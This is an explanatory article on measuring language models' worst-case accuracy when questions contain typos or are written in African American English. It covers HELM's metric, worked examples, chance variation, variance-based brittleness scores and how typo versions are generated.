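# How typos and dialect affect the worst-case accuracy of language models

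## What does it mean for a language model to be robust to typos and dialect?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply; chatbots are its most familiar use. Researchers mostly test these models in correctly spelled Standard American English, but many users don't write that way. A model is robust to typos and dialect if it answers questions that contain typos or are written in other dialects as accurately as it answers the same questions in correctly spelled Standard American English.

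Here is one question in three forms:

- How many hearts does an octopus have?
- How many heartts does an octopus have?
- How many hearts do an octopus have?

The right answer is three each time. The misspelled form is an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, for which Moradi and Samwald (2021) wrote software that inserts such errors into test questions. The last form follows the grammar of African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. In that variety, a present-tense verb often keeps the same form after "an octopus" as after "they".

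A robust model gives the correct answer, "three", to every version of the question. A model that answers the clean version correctly but answers "eight" to the misspelled one is not robust, even if it scores highly on clean text. Consistency alone is not enough, since a model could answer "two" every time. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions for which a model answers every tested version correctly.

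### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators put each question to the model, compare the reply with the known answer (the reference) and average the results. The comparison is easy when the model only has to pick option A, B, C or D. Exact match scores a reply 1 if it is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. Some benchmarks use a looser form that ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles.

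Scoring free-text answers requires more tolerance, because two people can both be right and still choose different words. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) saw this among human readers in *SQuAD*, a reading test with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. One reader might answer "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference and a model gives the shorter one, the model gets no credit under exact match.

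The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, awards partial credit for shared words. After dropping "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two. Both of the model's words occur in the reference, so its precision is 2/2, or 1. They cover two of the reference's four words, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The choice of metric matters. On the SQuAD test set, human readers scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential phrases that one reader included and another left out.

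Many of the numbers on robustness come from a large Stanford evaluation known as HELM. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses "accuracy" for whichever metric suits the test, so the same score can mean different things on different tests. On a multiple-choice test, 60% accuracy means 60 questions right out of 100. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories that HELM scores by F1, it means an average word overlap of 0.60, which could come from many half-right answers.

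Evaluators also have to show the model what kind of reply they want. A basic language model continues whatever text it receives, so they place a few solved questions, called in-context examples, before the real one. For a HELM anatomy question, the prompt (the whole text given to the model) opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Solved examples follow, each ending in the correct letter. The test question comes last and ends with "Answer:", leaving the model to supply the letter. HELM used five in-context examples and kept the same five for every question in a test. Scores can vary with the choice of examples, so Liang and colleagues ran everything three times, using a different set each time.

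Most language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than letter by letter. A common word like "hearts" may be a single token, while "heartts", which rarely appears in the text that models learn from, will probably be split into several. Two spellings that a person sees as differing by one letter can therefore be quite different inputs to the model.

### Noise, attacks and changed questions

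A perturbation is a change to the text of a test question that should leave its correct answer the same. Research on robustness also covers two other kinds of altered input, and mixing them up leads to bad comparisons.

Ordinary perturbations imitate natural noise, such as doubled letters, letters from neighbouring keys and frequently misspelled words. Researchers use them to estimate how a model performs on everyday typing. Liang and colleagues used only changes that are "both natural and relatively mild", such as lower-casing and common misspellings.

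*Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial attack as a method of perturbing the input to degrade a particular model's accuracy. The attacker tries many alterations, checks how each one changes the output and keeps those that cause a failure. Inputs found this way show that a model can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often it will, because the attacker discards the harmless alterations. HELM left out such searches because each one takes many queries to the model under attack.

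The phrase "worst case" can be confusing because it is used in both settings. In HELM it means the worst result among a few versions that the evaluators prepared without looking at the model. A model may pass all of those and still fail on a misspelling that nobody tried, so the score is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a determined attacker. Tan and colleagues had already argued that hand-written test sets inevitably overestimate worst-case performance. They propose still searching for inputs that make the model fail, but only within one kind of real variation, such as grammatical variation, so that the failures they find could happen to real users.

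Other edits change the right answer. Moradi and Samwald turn "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" A model that answers "Mars" to both is stable but gets the second question wrong. A model should therefore respond to negations while ignoring typos. HELM tested separately whether models respond to edits that change the answer, using contrast sets, which are examples that the makers of a dataset have rewritten by hand so that the answer changes. These existed for only two of its main tests. On one of them, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, GLM-130B from Tsinghua University was among the most accurate models and still lost more than 8% on the rewritten reviews.

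Whether an edit changes the correct answer has to be checked. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people altered texts beside the originals. For character-level slips and mild word changes, such as a repeated word or a different tense, the participants judged that 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negations and shuffled word order, they judged that only 39% still made sense and fitted the original answer, 12% made sense but needed a different answer, and 49% no longer made sense. A model's errors on texts that no longer make sense are little evidence of a weakness.

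### Why a dialect is not a typo

One of Moradi and Samwald's perturbations swaps singular and plural verb forms, which they describe as simulating a common error. For example, it turns "What does a barometer measure?" into "What do a barometer measure?" The changed sentence is a mistake if the writer is using Standard American English, but it is correct in African American English. The model receives the same text and gives the same output whether or not the writer made a mistake.

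Unlike typos, dialects have systematic grammar. *VALUE* (2022), a benchmark that converts existing English tests into African American English, uses explicit rules for 11 features of the dialect, and fluent speakers judged whether the results were acceptable. *VALUE* also warns against taking the rules too literally, because speakers choose which features to use and when. A text with every possible feature is therefore a stress test rather than a sample of how anyone talks.

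A loss of accuracy on dialect is therefore a reliability problem, as with typos, because the model gets a question wrong that it could answer in other words. It also means the model serves some people worse than others. Everyone makes typos, though language learners surely make more, and a writer who notices one can fix it. A speaker of African American English has made no error to fix, and the lost accuracy affects the same people every time they use the system. Liang and colleagues cite an argument that such deficits are harmful in themselves, because they risk reinforcing a stigma that has long denied the dialect's speakers social opportunities.

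HELM classifies typos under "robustness" and dialect under "fairness", although the arithmetic for the two is the same. Tan and colleagues would go further and replace "robustness" with "reliability", which requires testers to say which communities a system will serve. They quote an engineering definition of robustness as functioning correctly given "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", and they object to researchers' habit of calling any unfamiliar input "noisy". The objection is fair, but "robustness" remains in common use, and the term does no harm as long as nobody takes it to mean that dialect is damaged text.

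The tests measure only whether the answer is right, so they don't show how a model should reply. Liang and colleagues ask whether a model should respond to a question in African American English in the same dialect, but they leave this open.

### From machine translation to HELM

Decades of reading research have documented that people read through typos with little effort. That neural networks do not became clear in machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) corrupted the input to three translation systems. One test swapped two neighbouring inner letters in every word of four or more letters, so that "noise" became "nosie". The German-to-English system Nematus fell from 34.2 to 3.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. Another test used real mistakes collected from sources such as Wikipedia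 edit histories and learners' essays, replacing every word that had a recorded error. This changed about 40% of the German words and lowered Nematus's score to 10.7. A German speaker translated a heavily scrambled passage without difficulty.

The severity of these tests (the share of words they alter) was far higher than in ordinary typing, so the size of the collapse doesn't predict how models would perform in daily use. But Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words, and even small amounts of noise lowered quality considerably.

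Over the next few years the tests became broader and easier to reuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking inside it. Its CheckList tool separates invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, from tests in which it should change in a known direction. One invariance test swapped two adjacent letters in tweets to airlines, for instance changing "thanks" to "thakns". After the swap, commercial systems that label text as positive or negative gave a different label to 5.6% (Microsoft), 10.2% (Google) and 10.4% (Amazon) of the tweets.

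Those rates measure how often the output changed, not how much accuracy fell. An invariance test needs no reference answers, so a system passes if it gives the same wrong answer before and after the typo, even though that answer counts as an error in worst-case accuracy.

Moradi and Samwald measured accuracy or similar metrics on five tasks with four models of the time. On question answering, the strongest model, RoBERTa, scored 94.9 on clean text, between 81.6 and 84.1 when a question contained one random character-level edit, and 72.5 with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) gathered 117 text transformations into a shared library, *NL-Augmenter*. HELM later took much of its code for adding typos from this library.

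These studies used different models, tasks and alterations, so their results cannot be compared directly. Language model evaluation in general had the same problem. Liang and colleagues found that before their work, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the tests they considered central, and some prominent models had no tests in common.

HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, using the same tests and prompts. Its 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a particular domain and language, ranged from question answering to detecting toxic comments. Coverage of the core scenarios rose to 96.0%. Bommasani, Liang and Lee explain in *Language Models are Changing AI* that HELM kept the prompts fixed so that a result could be credited to the model rather than to how it was prompted.

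Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on both clean and perturbed questions in 14 of their 16 scenarios. They left out the two summarisation scenarios because it is hard to say how a summary should change when the article contains typos. Measuring both in the same scenarios matters for robustness because it lets readers compare a model's clean score with its scores under typos and dialect, and compare both gaps across models. The scores describe models from 2022 and earlier. Most of the gaps were modest, but a few were large. One of the most accurate models fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA.

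## How is worst-case accuracy calculated?

Evaluators put every version of every question to the model and score each reply. For each question they keep only the lowest score, and then they average those lowest scores over all the questions. HELM's formula is:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is the text of question i, and yᵢ is its reference answer. Each transformation Tⱼ turns the question into one of its versions. The metric m scores the model's reply, for example by exact match or F1. The term minⱼ is the lowest score among a question's versions, and Σᵢ adds up these lowest scores for all the questions.

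One of the transformations always leaves the question unchanged, so the lowest score for a question can't exceed the score on its original text, and worst-case accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. A model that answers the original wrongly gets no credit for answering a misspelled version correctly.

A question's minimum score falls more gradually with F1 than with exact match, where one wrong reply reduces it to 0. Suppose a model's reply to a NarrativeQA question scores 0.8 on the original and 0.5 when the question contains typos. That question contributes 0.5 to the average. A large fall in worst-case F1 can therefore come from many answers that got somewhat worse, even if none became entirely wrong.

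For each question, HELM takes the lowest score across its robustness edits (typos and similar slips) and, separately, the lowest across its fairness edits. Both sets include the original question. The fairness edits include changes to dialect and swaps of words that mark the race or gender of people in the text, so a fairness score can reflect more than dialect.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in three versions. A 1 is a correct answer and a 0 is a wrong one.

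| Question | Original | Typo | Dialect | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** |

The model got 11 of the 15 answers right, so its mean accuracy over versions is 73.3%. Its accuracy is lowest on the dialect version, at 60%. Its worst-case accuracy is 40%, because it answered only two of the five questions, 3 and 4, correctly in every version.

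Worst-case accuracy can never be higher than the score on the worst version, because a question counts as a failure if the model gets any version of it wrong. For example, Question 1 counts as a failure because the model gets it wrong with a typo, even though it answers correctly in dialect.

The averages at the foot of the version columns aren't enough to work out worst-case accuracy. The model made one error on the originals, one on the typos and two on the dialect versions. If those errors had fallen on four different questions, worst-case accuracy would be 20%. If they had overlapped as much as possible, it would be 60%. Readers who have only a table of accuracies by perturbation can't tell how much the errors overlap, so evaluators need to publish the results for each question.

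HELM also scores typos and dialect separately. The lower of the original and typo scores is 60%, as is the lower of the original and dialect scores. Neither score measures the share of questions the model answers correctly in all three versions, which is only 40%.

Published studies use all three summaries. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) reports the mean score over the altered versions alongside the score on the originals. In the example, that mean would be 70%, since it leaves out the originals. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-version measure. It sorts perturbations into groups, such as changes to words, and gives the drop from the clean score to the score on the lowest-scoring perturbation in the group. In the example, that drop would be 20 points, while the drop to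 worst-case accuracy is 40.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also takes a minimum for each question, as HELM does, but it uses fluent rewordings rather than typos. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small test of instruction-following, and people checked and corrected them. A second model then compared each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the percentage chance that the tested model's reply was better, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good. "Worst prompt performance" is the lowest score across the original request and its ten paraphrases, averaged over all requests.

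The choice of summary statistic can change which model scores higher. In Cao and colleagues' results, Google's Gemma-1.1-7b has a higher mean than Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat (31.04 against 29.18) but slightly lower worst prompt performance (8.73 against 9.38).

The best measure depends on what the reader wants to know. The mean over versions estimates how often users get a right answer, if every version is equally common. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every version. For a speaker of African American English, average accuracy on the dialect versions, which HELM also calculates, may be the most useful number because it estimates how often the model answers that person correctly. If the model had answered question 5 correctly in dialect, dialect accuracy would have risen to 80%, but worst-case accuracy would have stayed the same.

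### How chance lowers the minimum

Worst-case accuracy takes the minimum over several versions of each question, so it can fall below standard accuracy even when typos and dialect have no effect on the model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any version of a question correctly, independently on each try. Its standard accuracy is 90%. The chance that it answers two versions correctly is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance for five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its worst-case accuracy over five versions would be 31 points below its standard accuracy.

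This is an extreme case, since it assumes the model has the same chance of getting each question right. At the other extreme, a model might always get the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong. Its worst-case accuracy would stay at 90% however many harmless versions the evaluators tried. Most models presumably fall somewhere in between. If a model always gets 80% of the questions right and has an even chance on the other 20%, its standard accuracy is again 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 85% over two versions and about 81% over five, and it can never fall below 80% by chance alone.

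Why would a model give different answers to the same text? The model assigns a score to each possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities before picking one. The probability of token i is

e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, at any temperature above zero the software draws the token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. At zero it takes the likeliest token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

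Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) ran five models at that setting ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, without changing the prompts. It applied the same minimum as HELM, counting a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in all ten runs.

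OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions ten times, with identical wording each time. Its median run scored 69%. Its worst-case score, which counts a question as correct only if every run answered it correctly, was 25 points lower, at 44%. Of the other 56 questions, GPT-4o got 12 wrong every time and 44 right in some runs and wrong in others. With an independent 69% chance of getting each question right in each run, it would have got only about 2% of them right all ten times, so the variation between runs was concentrated in part of the test.

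The size of the effect varies greatly. On a task about following directions, the same model's median was 98.8% and its minimum was 98.4%. On college mathematics, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B had a median of 31.5% and a minimum of 3%. Atil and colleagues also found that longer replies tended to be less stable. These figures show how large the effect can be, but it may differ in current models, since the ones tested date from 2024 or earlier.

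Atil and colleagues suspect that the cause is how providers speed up their services, for instance by processing several users' requests together. They couldn't check this inside the commercial services, but when they ran the small model Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without these speed-ups, its results were the same every time.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much a token's probability varies between runs on different hardware and settings. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Chance variation should therefore reduce worst-case accuracy only a little when a model gives one answer a probability near 1, but it could reduce it a lot when two answers are about equally likely.

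### Why the number of versions matters

Adding another version of a question can only lower its minimum score or leave it unchanged. A model tested on ten versions therefore tends to look worse than the same model tested on two, even if all the versions are equally hard.

Cao and colleagues measured how much the number of wordings affects the worst score. They took Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on all eleven wordings and calculated what the worst score would have been with fewer of them, averaging over every possible selection.

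| Number of wordings | Average worst score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 |
| 3 | 17.48 |
| 5 | 13.95 |
| 8 | 11.19 |
| 11 | 9.38 |

Every row uses the same model, requests and replies, so the increase in the number of versions of each request is enough to lower the score by two thirds. A worst-case score of 21 from a study with two versions and a score of 9 from a study with eleven could therefore describe the same model. Comparing two studies would require recalculating both scores with the same number of versions, and the versions would also have to be similar in kind and severity.

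Repeated runs on the clean text would show how much of a drop is due to chance. If a test has five versions of each question, the evaluators can ask the model the original question five times at the same settings and take the minimum of those five scores. Suppose the 90% model from above scores 50% over five real versions, a drop of 40 points from its standard accuracy. Five clean runs would give about 59%, so chance accounts for about 31 of those points and the perturbations for the remaining 9. The number of clean runs has to match the number of versions, for the same reason that two studies have to use the same number of versions.

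For a fully deterministic model the control changes nothing, since five clean runs give five identical answers. But a deterministic model can still have close calls, and a harmless edit may tip them either way. The way to see this is to count gains as well as losses. With one altered version and right-or-wrong scoring:

- drop in average accuracy = share of answers that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right
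- drop in worst-case accuracy = share of answers that go from right to wrong

In the worked example, the typo makes the model's answer to question 1 wrong and its answer to question 5 right. Average accuracy stays the same, but taking the lower of the original and typo scores on each question gives a result 20 points below the original. Typos make this model inconsistent, which is a fault, but they don't make it less accurate. A reader who sees only the 20-point drop might confuse the two, so evaluators should report both figures.

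In real tests, small changes to how a question is written often turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama2-Chat whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and included a passage that contained the answer. The model wrongly said yes. When they capitalized the first letter and removed the question mark, it correctly said no. It was also right when the whole question was in capitals, but wrong when they capitalized the first letter and kept the question mark. The model was probably almost evenly split between yes and no.

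### Other measures and their faults

Many studies report a relative drop instead of a drop in percentage points. The usual formula is 1 − (score on altered versions / score on the original). The same loss in points produces a larger relative drop for a weaker model. A fall from 80% to 70% is a relative drop of 12.5%, while a fall from 20% to 10% is a relative drop of 50%.

Ackerman and colleagues found worse problems when evaluators calculate the relative drop for each question and then average. The measure is lopsided: a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. It is also undefined when the original score is zero and the altered score isn't, because it would require dividing by zero. Evaluators usually leave such questions out. With right-or-wrong scoring, this removes every question on which the model could have improved, leaving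 only those on which its score could stay the same or fall.

The worked example shows the bias. The relative drop is 50% for questions 1 and 2, zero for questions 3 and 4, and undefined for question 5, so the average over the first four questions is 25%. The relative drop calculated from the overall averages, 80% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions, is only 12.5%.

Testing only the questions that a model first answered correctly has the same flaw more obviously. The model starts with a score of 100% on the clean text, so its score can only fall. Chance alone will lower it. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would score 90% on average when asked the same questions again, and would appear to have lost 10 points. Each model is also tested on a different set of questions, which makes models harder to compare. Worst-case accuracy can only fall too, but it keeps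 every question in the test.

Amazon's evaluation software, which Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, uses the average size of the change:

Δs = (1/P) × Σᵢ |s − s̄ᵢ|

s is the score on the original, s̄ᵢ is the score on altered version i, and P is the number of altered versions. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a gain counts the same as an equal loss. This makes Δs a reasonable measure of instability but a misleading measure of harm. In the worked example, Δs is 0.3, or 30 points, although average accuracy is only 10 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. Schwöbel and colleagues nevertheless call it a "performance drop" when they use it to choose between models.

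A low Δs can also be misleading. One model in their case study scored zero by exact match on a sample of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its Δs was also zero, the best possible result, because its answers were wrong both with and without typos. Any measure of change should therefore be reported alongside the accuracy.

Ackerman and colleagues propose to replace the relative drop with Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions:

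h = 2 × arcsin(√altered score) − 2 × arcsin(√original score)

They divide Cohen's h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5 and the reverse rise gives 0.5, and the formula also works when the original score is zero. They report the average both with and without the minus signs. For Mixtral on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.16, so most of the rises and falls cancelled out. Cohen's h removes the faults of the relative drop, but the plain drop in points is also symmetric and defined at zero. Few readers will have a feel for what −0.04 means, so points seem preferable for most purposes.

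### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues take a different approach. They ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much comes from the wording. They record a 1 or a 0 for each question under each perturbation and split the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

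Y is the result, D is the question, P is the perturbation, E stands for an average and Var for variance. The question-difficulty part, Var_D(E_P[Y | D]), measures how much the average result over a question's versions differs from question to question. The wording part, E_D[Var_P(Y | D)], measures how much results vary between versions of the same question, averaged over questions.

In the worked example, the five questions have averages of 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1/3. The variance of those averages, 0.062, is the question-difficulty part. Questions 1, 2 and 5 each have a variance of 2/9 between versions, and questions 3 and 4 have none, so the wording part is their average, 0.133. The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total variance of 0.196, or 68%.

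To score a model across several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up its wording parts and divide by the sum of its total variances:

Πₘ = Σ_b P_mb / Σ_b V_mb

P_mb is the variance due to wording for model m on benchmark b, and V_mb is the total variance. A benchmark's score is calculated in the same way, by adding over models. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models tested, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

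The brittleness score is the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from wording, so it can be high for a model that loses very little accuracy when the wording changes. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions in three versions each. Model A gets 98 questions right every time and the other two right in two versions out of three. Model B gets 50 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and ten right in two versions out of three. Worst-case accuracy is about one point below the mean for A and about seven points below it for B. Yet A's brittleness score is 67% and B's is 9%, because A's results have almost no other variation and its two unstable questions account for most of the total. A brittleness score can't show whether a model is safe to use with misspelled questions, and it shouldn't be used to rank models of very different accuracy.

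The same caution applies to benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of this material, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible explanation on hard questions. A model that cannot identify the right answer among four options may well change its guess after any small edit, and the formula counts each change as brittleness.

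Chance causes trouble here as well. Romanou and colleagues derive a longer formula that includes the run, R:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The added part, E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)], is the variation between runs of exactly the same text. Measuring it requires repeated runs, but the paper uses only one run per version. Any random variation is therefore counted in the wording part, so the paper describes that part as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound can be loose. The model that is right 90% of the time at random would get a brittleness score of about 80% over five versions, although wording has no effect on its answers.

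They assume that variation between runs is negligible at nearly deterministic settings. Atil and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this for models that run on a provider's servers, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Running the clean questions a few times would show whether the variation is negligible.

### Why the tested worst is not the true worst

All these measures cover only the versions that somebody tried, and the number of possible versions is enormous. "How many hearts does an octopus have?" contains 30 letters. Replacing one of them with another letter gives 750 possible misspellings, and replacing two gives more than 270,000. These counts exclude doubled letters, missing letters and every change of grammar.

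A small sample will usually miss rare failures. Suppose 1% of the 750 single-letter misspellings make a model answer the octopus question wrongly. Its true worst-case score on that question is zero, but a tester who tried five misspellings at random would find no harmful ones about 95% of the time and would record the question as safe.

Cao and colleagues tried several ways to predict which wording of a prompt a model would handle worst, and none worked well. The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. The same paraphrase was the worst for all three sizes of Llama 2 in only 2% of cases. Models did not consistently reply better or worse when the text of a prompt was more predictable to them. The researchers also showed models two wordings of a request and asked which would lead to the better reply. Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly only 59% of the time even when the choice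 was between the best and the worst wording, where guessing would give 50%.

The remaining option is to try many versions of each question, as an adversarial search does. Each failure it finds proves that the true worst-case accuracy is lower than the sample's estimate, provided that the altered question still has the same answer. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, since a longer or better search might find one. Search results, like minimums, are hard to compare unless they cover the same number of attempted versions.

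A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that limits the damage from every change in a defined set, including changes that nobody has tried. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves that for small, local changes, a system's vulnerability is at most one minus the probability that its decision stays the same under such changes. Such a bound covers only the changes in its definition, so a proof about small edits wouldn't extend to dialect, which can alter many words of a question at once.

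## How are typos and dialect versions made, and do they keep the question the same?

Most robustness tests use software to alter the questions in a benchmark with known answers. This saves writing new questions, but it works only if the old answers still apply. The alterations should also resemble what people write. These requirements can conflict because some real mistakes change the question, such as typing "15" instead of "16" in a maths problem.

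### HELM's recipe for typos

HELM makes its typo version of a question in four steps. Take "Which government said that it is moving to Paris?"

1. Put everything in lower case: "which government said that it is moving to paris?"
2. Contract every phrase that appears on a fixed list, such as "it is": "which government said that it's moving to paris?"
3. Try to misspell each word with a probability of 0.1, using a list of common misspellings: "which goverment said that it's moving to paris?"
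4. Replace each space with one, two or three spaces, shown here as dots: "which··goverment·said···that·it's··moving·to··paris?"

HELM takes its misspellings from a Wikipedia list of common errors and their correct forms. Its software looks up a correct word and chooses one of its misspellings at random. Many words aren't on the list and never change, so fewer than 10% of words end up misspelled.

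Short questions often get no misspellings. Even if all eight words in the example had entries, 43% of the copies would contain none (0.9⁸), whereas a 500-word passage could have up to 50 on average. The other steps change much more of the text. They lowercase every capital letter and, if the three widths are equally likely, widen two thirds of the gaps between words. For short questions, HELM's "typo" test therefore mostly measures how models handle missing capitals and uneven spacing.

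The four steps together produce one altered version of each question. Liang and colleagues combined them because testing each edit separately on every question would have cost far more. HELM's worst-case score for robustness is therefore the lower of the model's scores on the original question and the combined version. The model is also tested on only one random set of misspellings. When it fails, the score doesn't show whether the spelling, the spacing or the missing capitals caused the failure.

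### Imitating a keyboard

HELM's list includes spelling mistakes like "goverment" but not slips of the finger like "governmenr". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, an algorithm for imitating such slips in twelve languages.

The user sets a typo rate, and the algorithm multiplies it by the number of words. At 10%, the seven-word question "How many hearts does an octopus have?" should get 0.7 typos, which rounds to one. The algorithm then picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more typos in longer words. It picks "octopus" about 1.9 times as often as "an". Within the word it never picks the first letter, since errors there are rare, and it picks the last letter twice as often as the second. Finally, it chooses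 one of four kinds of error:

| Error | Chance | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | Type a neighbouring key from the same row | ocropus |
| Deletion | 28.25% | Leave the letter out | octpus |
| Transposition | 28.25% | Swap two adjacent letters that different hands type | ocotpus |
| Insertion | 15.25% | Add a neighbouring key after the letter | octyopus |

Insertions are less likely than the other three types of typo because a study of recorded keystrokes found them rarer. The rule about hands exists because transpositions happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. After each typo, the algorithm halves that word's chance of being picked again, but the word can still get a second typo. A typo rate of 40% therefore means 40 typos per 100 words, while the severity (the share of words altered) may be a little lower.

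Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's typos look real by showing people 30 sentences, half with typos from MulTypo and half with the same four kinds of error placed at random, without regard to the keyboard. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the 15 with random edits. MulTypo also did better in ten of the other eleven languages. In Arabic, people judged slightly more of the sentences with random edits natural, but the difference could be due to chance.

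The test was probably biased in MulTypo's favor. Its instructions described natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard and gave errors involving adjacent keys as an example. MulTypo takes adjacent keys into account and the random edits don't, so the instructions partly told participants what to look for. Participants still judged a third of MulTypo's English sentences unnatural. The test used typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, so some of those sentences were very noisy, and people found the typos less natural as the rate rose. The average of 10.0 therefore understates how believable MulTypo's light typos are and overstates how believable its heavy ones are.

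MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards. People make different errors on a phone, where autocorrect may fix a typo or change it to a correctly spelled word the writer didn't intend. Because MulTypo models finger slips, it can't produce the errors people make when they don't know how to spell a word, which HELM's list of misspellings does include.

### Mistakes that people really made

Researchers can use recorded mistakes instead of guessing how people type. Belinkov and Bisk took some of their typos from Wikipedia's edit histories, which show where an editor corrected a misspelled word. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a set of such errors called WikiTypos. The choice of method can greatly affect scores. At a typo rate of 40%, one small model scored 26.0 on maths problems with random edits, 36.2 with Wikipedia errors and 42.7 with MulTypo errors.

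Recorded errors have flaws too. WikiTypos includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which aren't typos. An edit history also holds only mistakes that one person saved and another noticed. People presumably check an encyclopedia article more carefully than a question to a chatbot, so the errors that survive are likely to be less obvious. When software moves an error into a new sentence, the misspelling is real, but the tester again decides how often errors occur and in which words.

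Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, used whole edits instead of extracting single words. Many reading tests use passages from Wikipedia, so they searched the articles' histories for each passage and replaced it with the version after the next edit. They left the questions unchanged and kept a revised passage only if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one question.

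Real people made these edits in context, which a typo generator can't reproduce, but most of the edits are not mistakes. Editors mainly improved the wording or added detail, and some updated facts or vandalised the page. The method therefore tests whether a model can handle a revised source rather than a user's typing. The filter is also imperfect, because an answer can still appear in a passage after an edit has made that answer wrong.

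### The same name for different edits

Studies that report results for "typos" may alter the text in very different ways. HELM misspells at most 10% of words on average. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. They use AugLy, a public library for altering text, images and other data. Other researchers use NL-Augmenter or write their own code.

Tran (2026) argues in *perturber* that this makes results from different studies hard to compare, and offers a shared catalogue of 68 named edits to address the problem. A researcher applies one edit at a time and supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Anyone who uses the same text, edit, settings and seed gets the same altered text, except when a language model writes the edit, since its output may differ each time.

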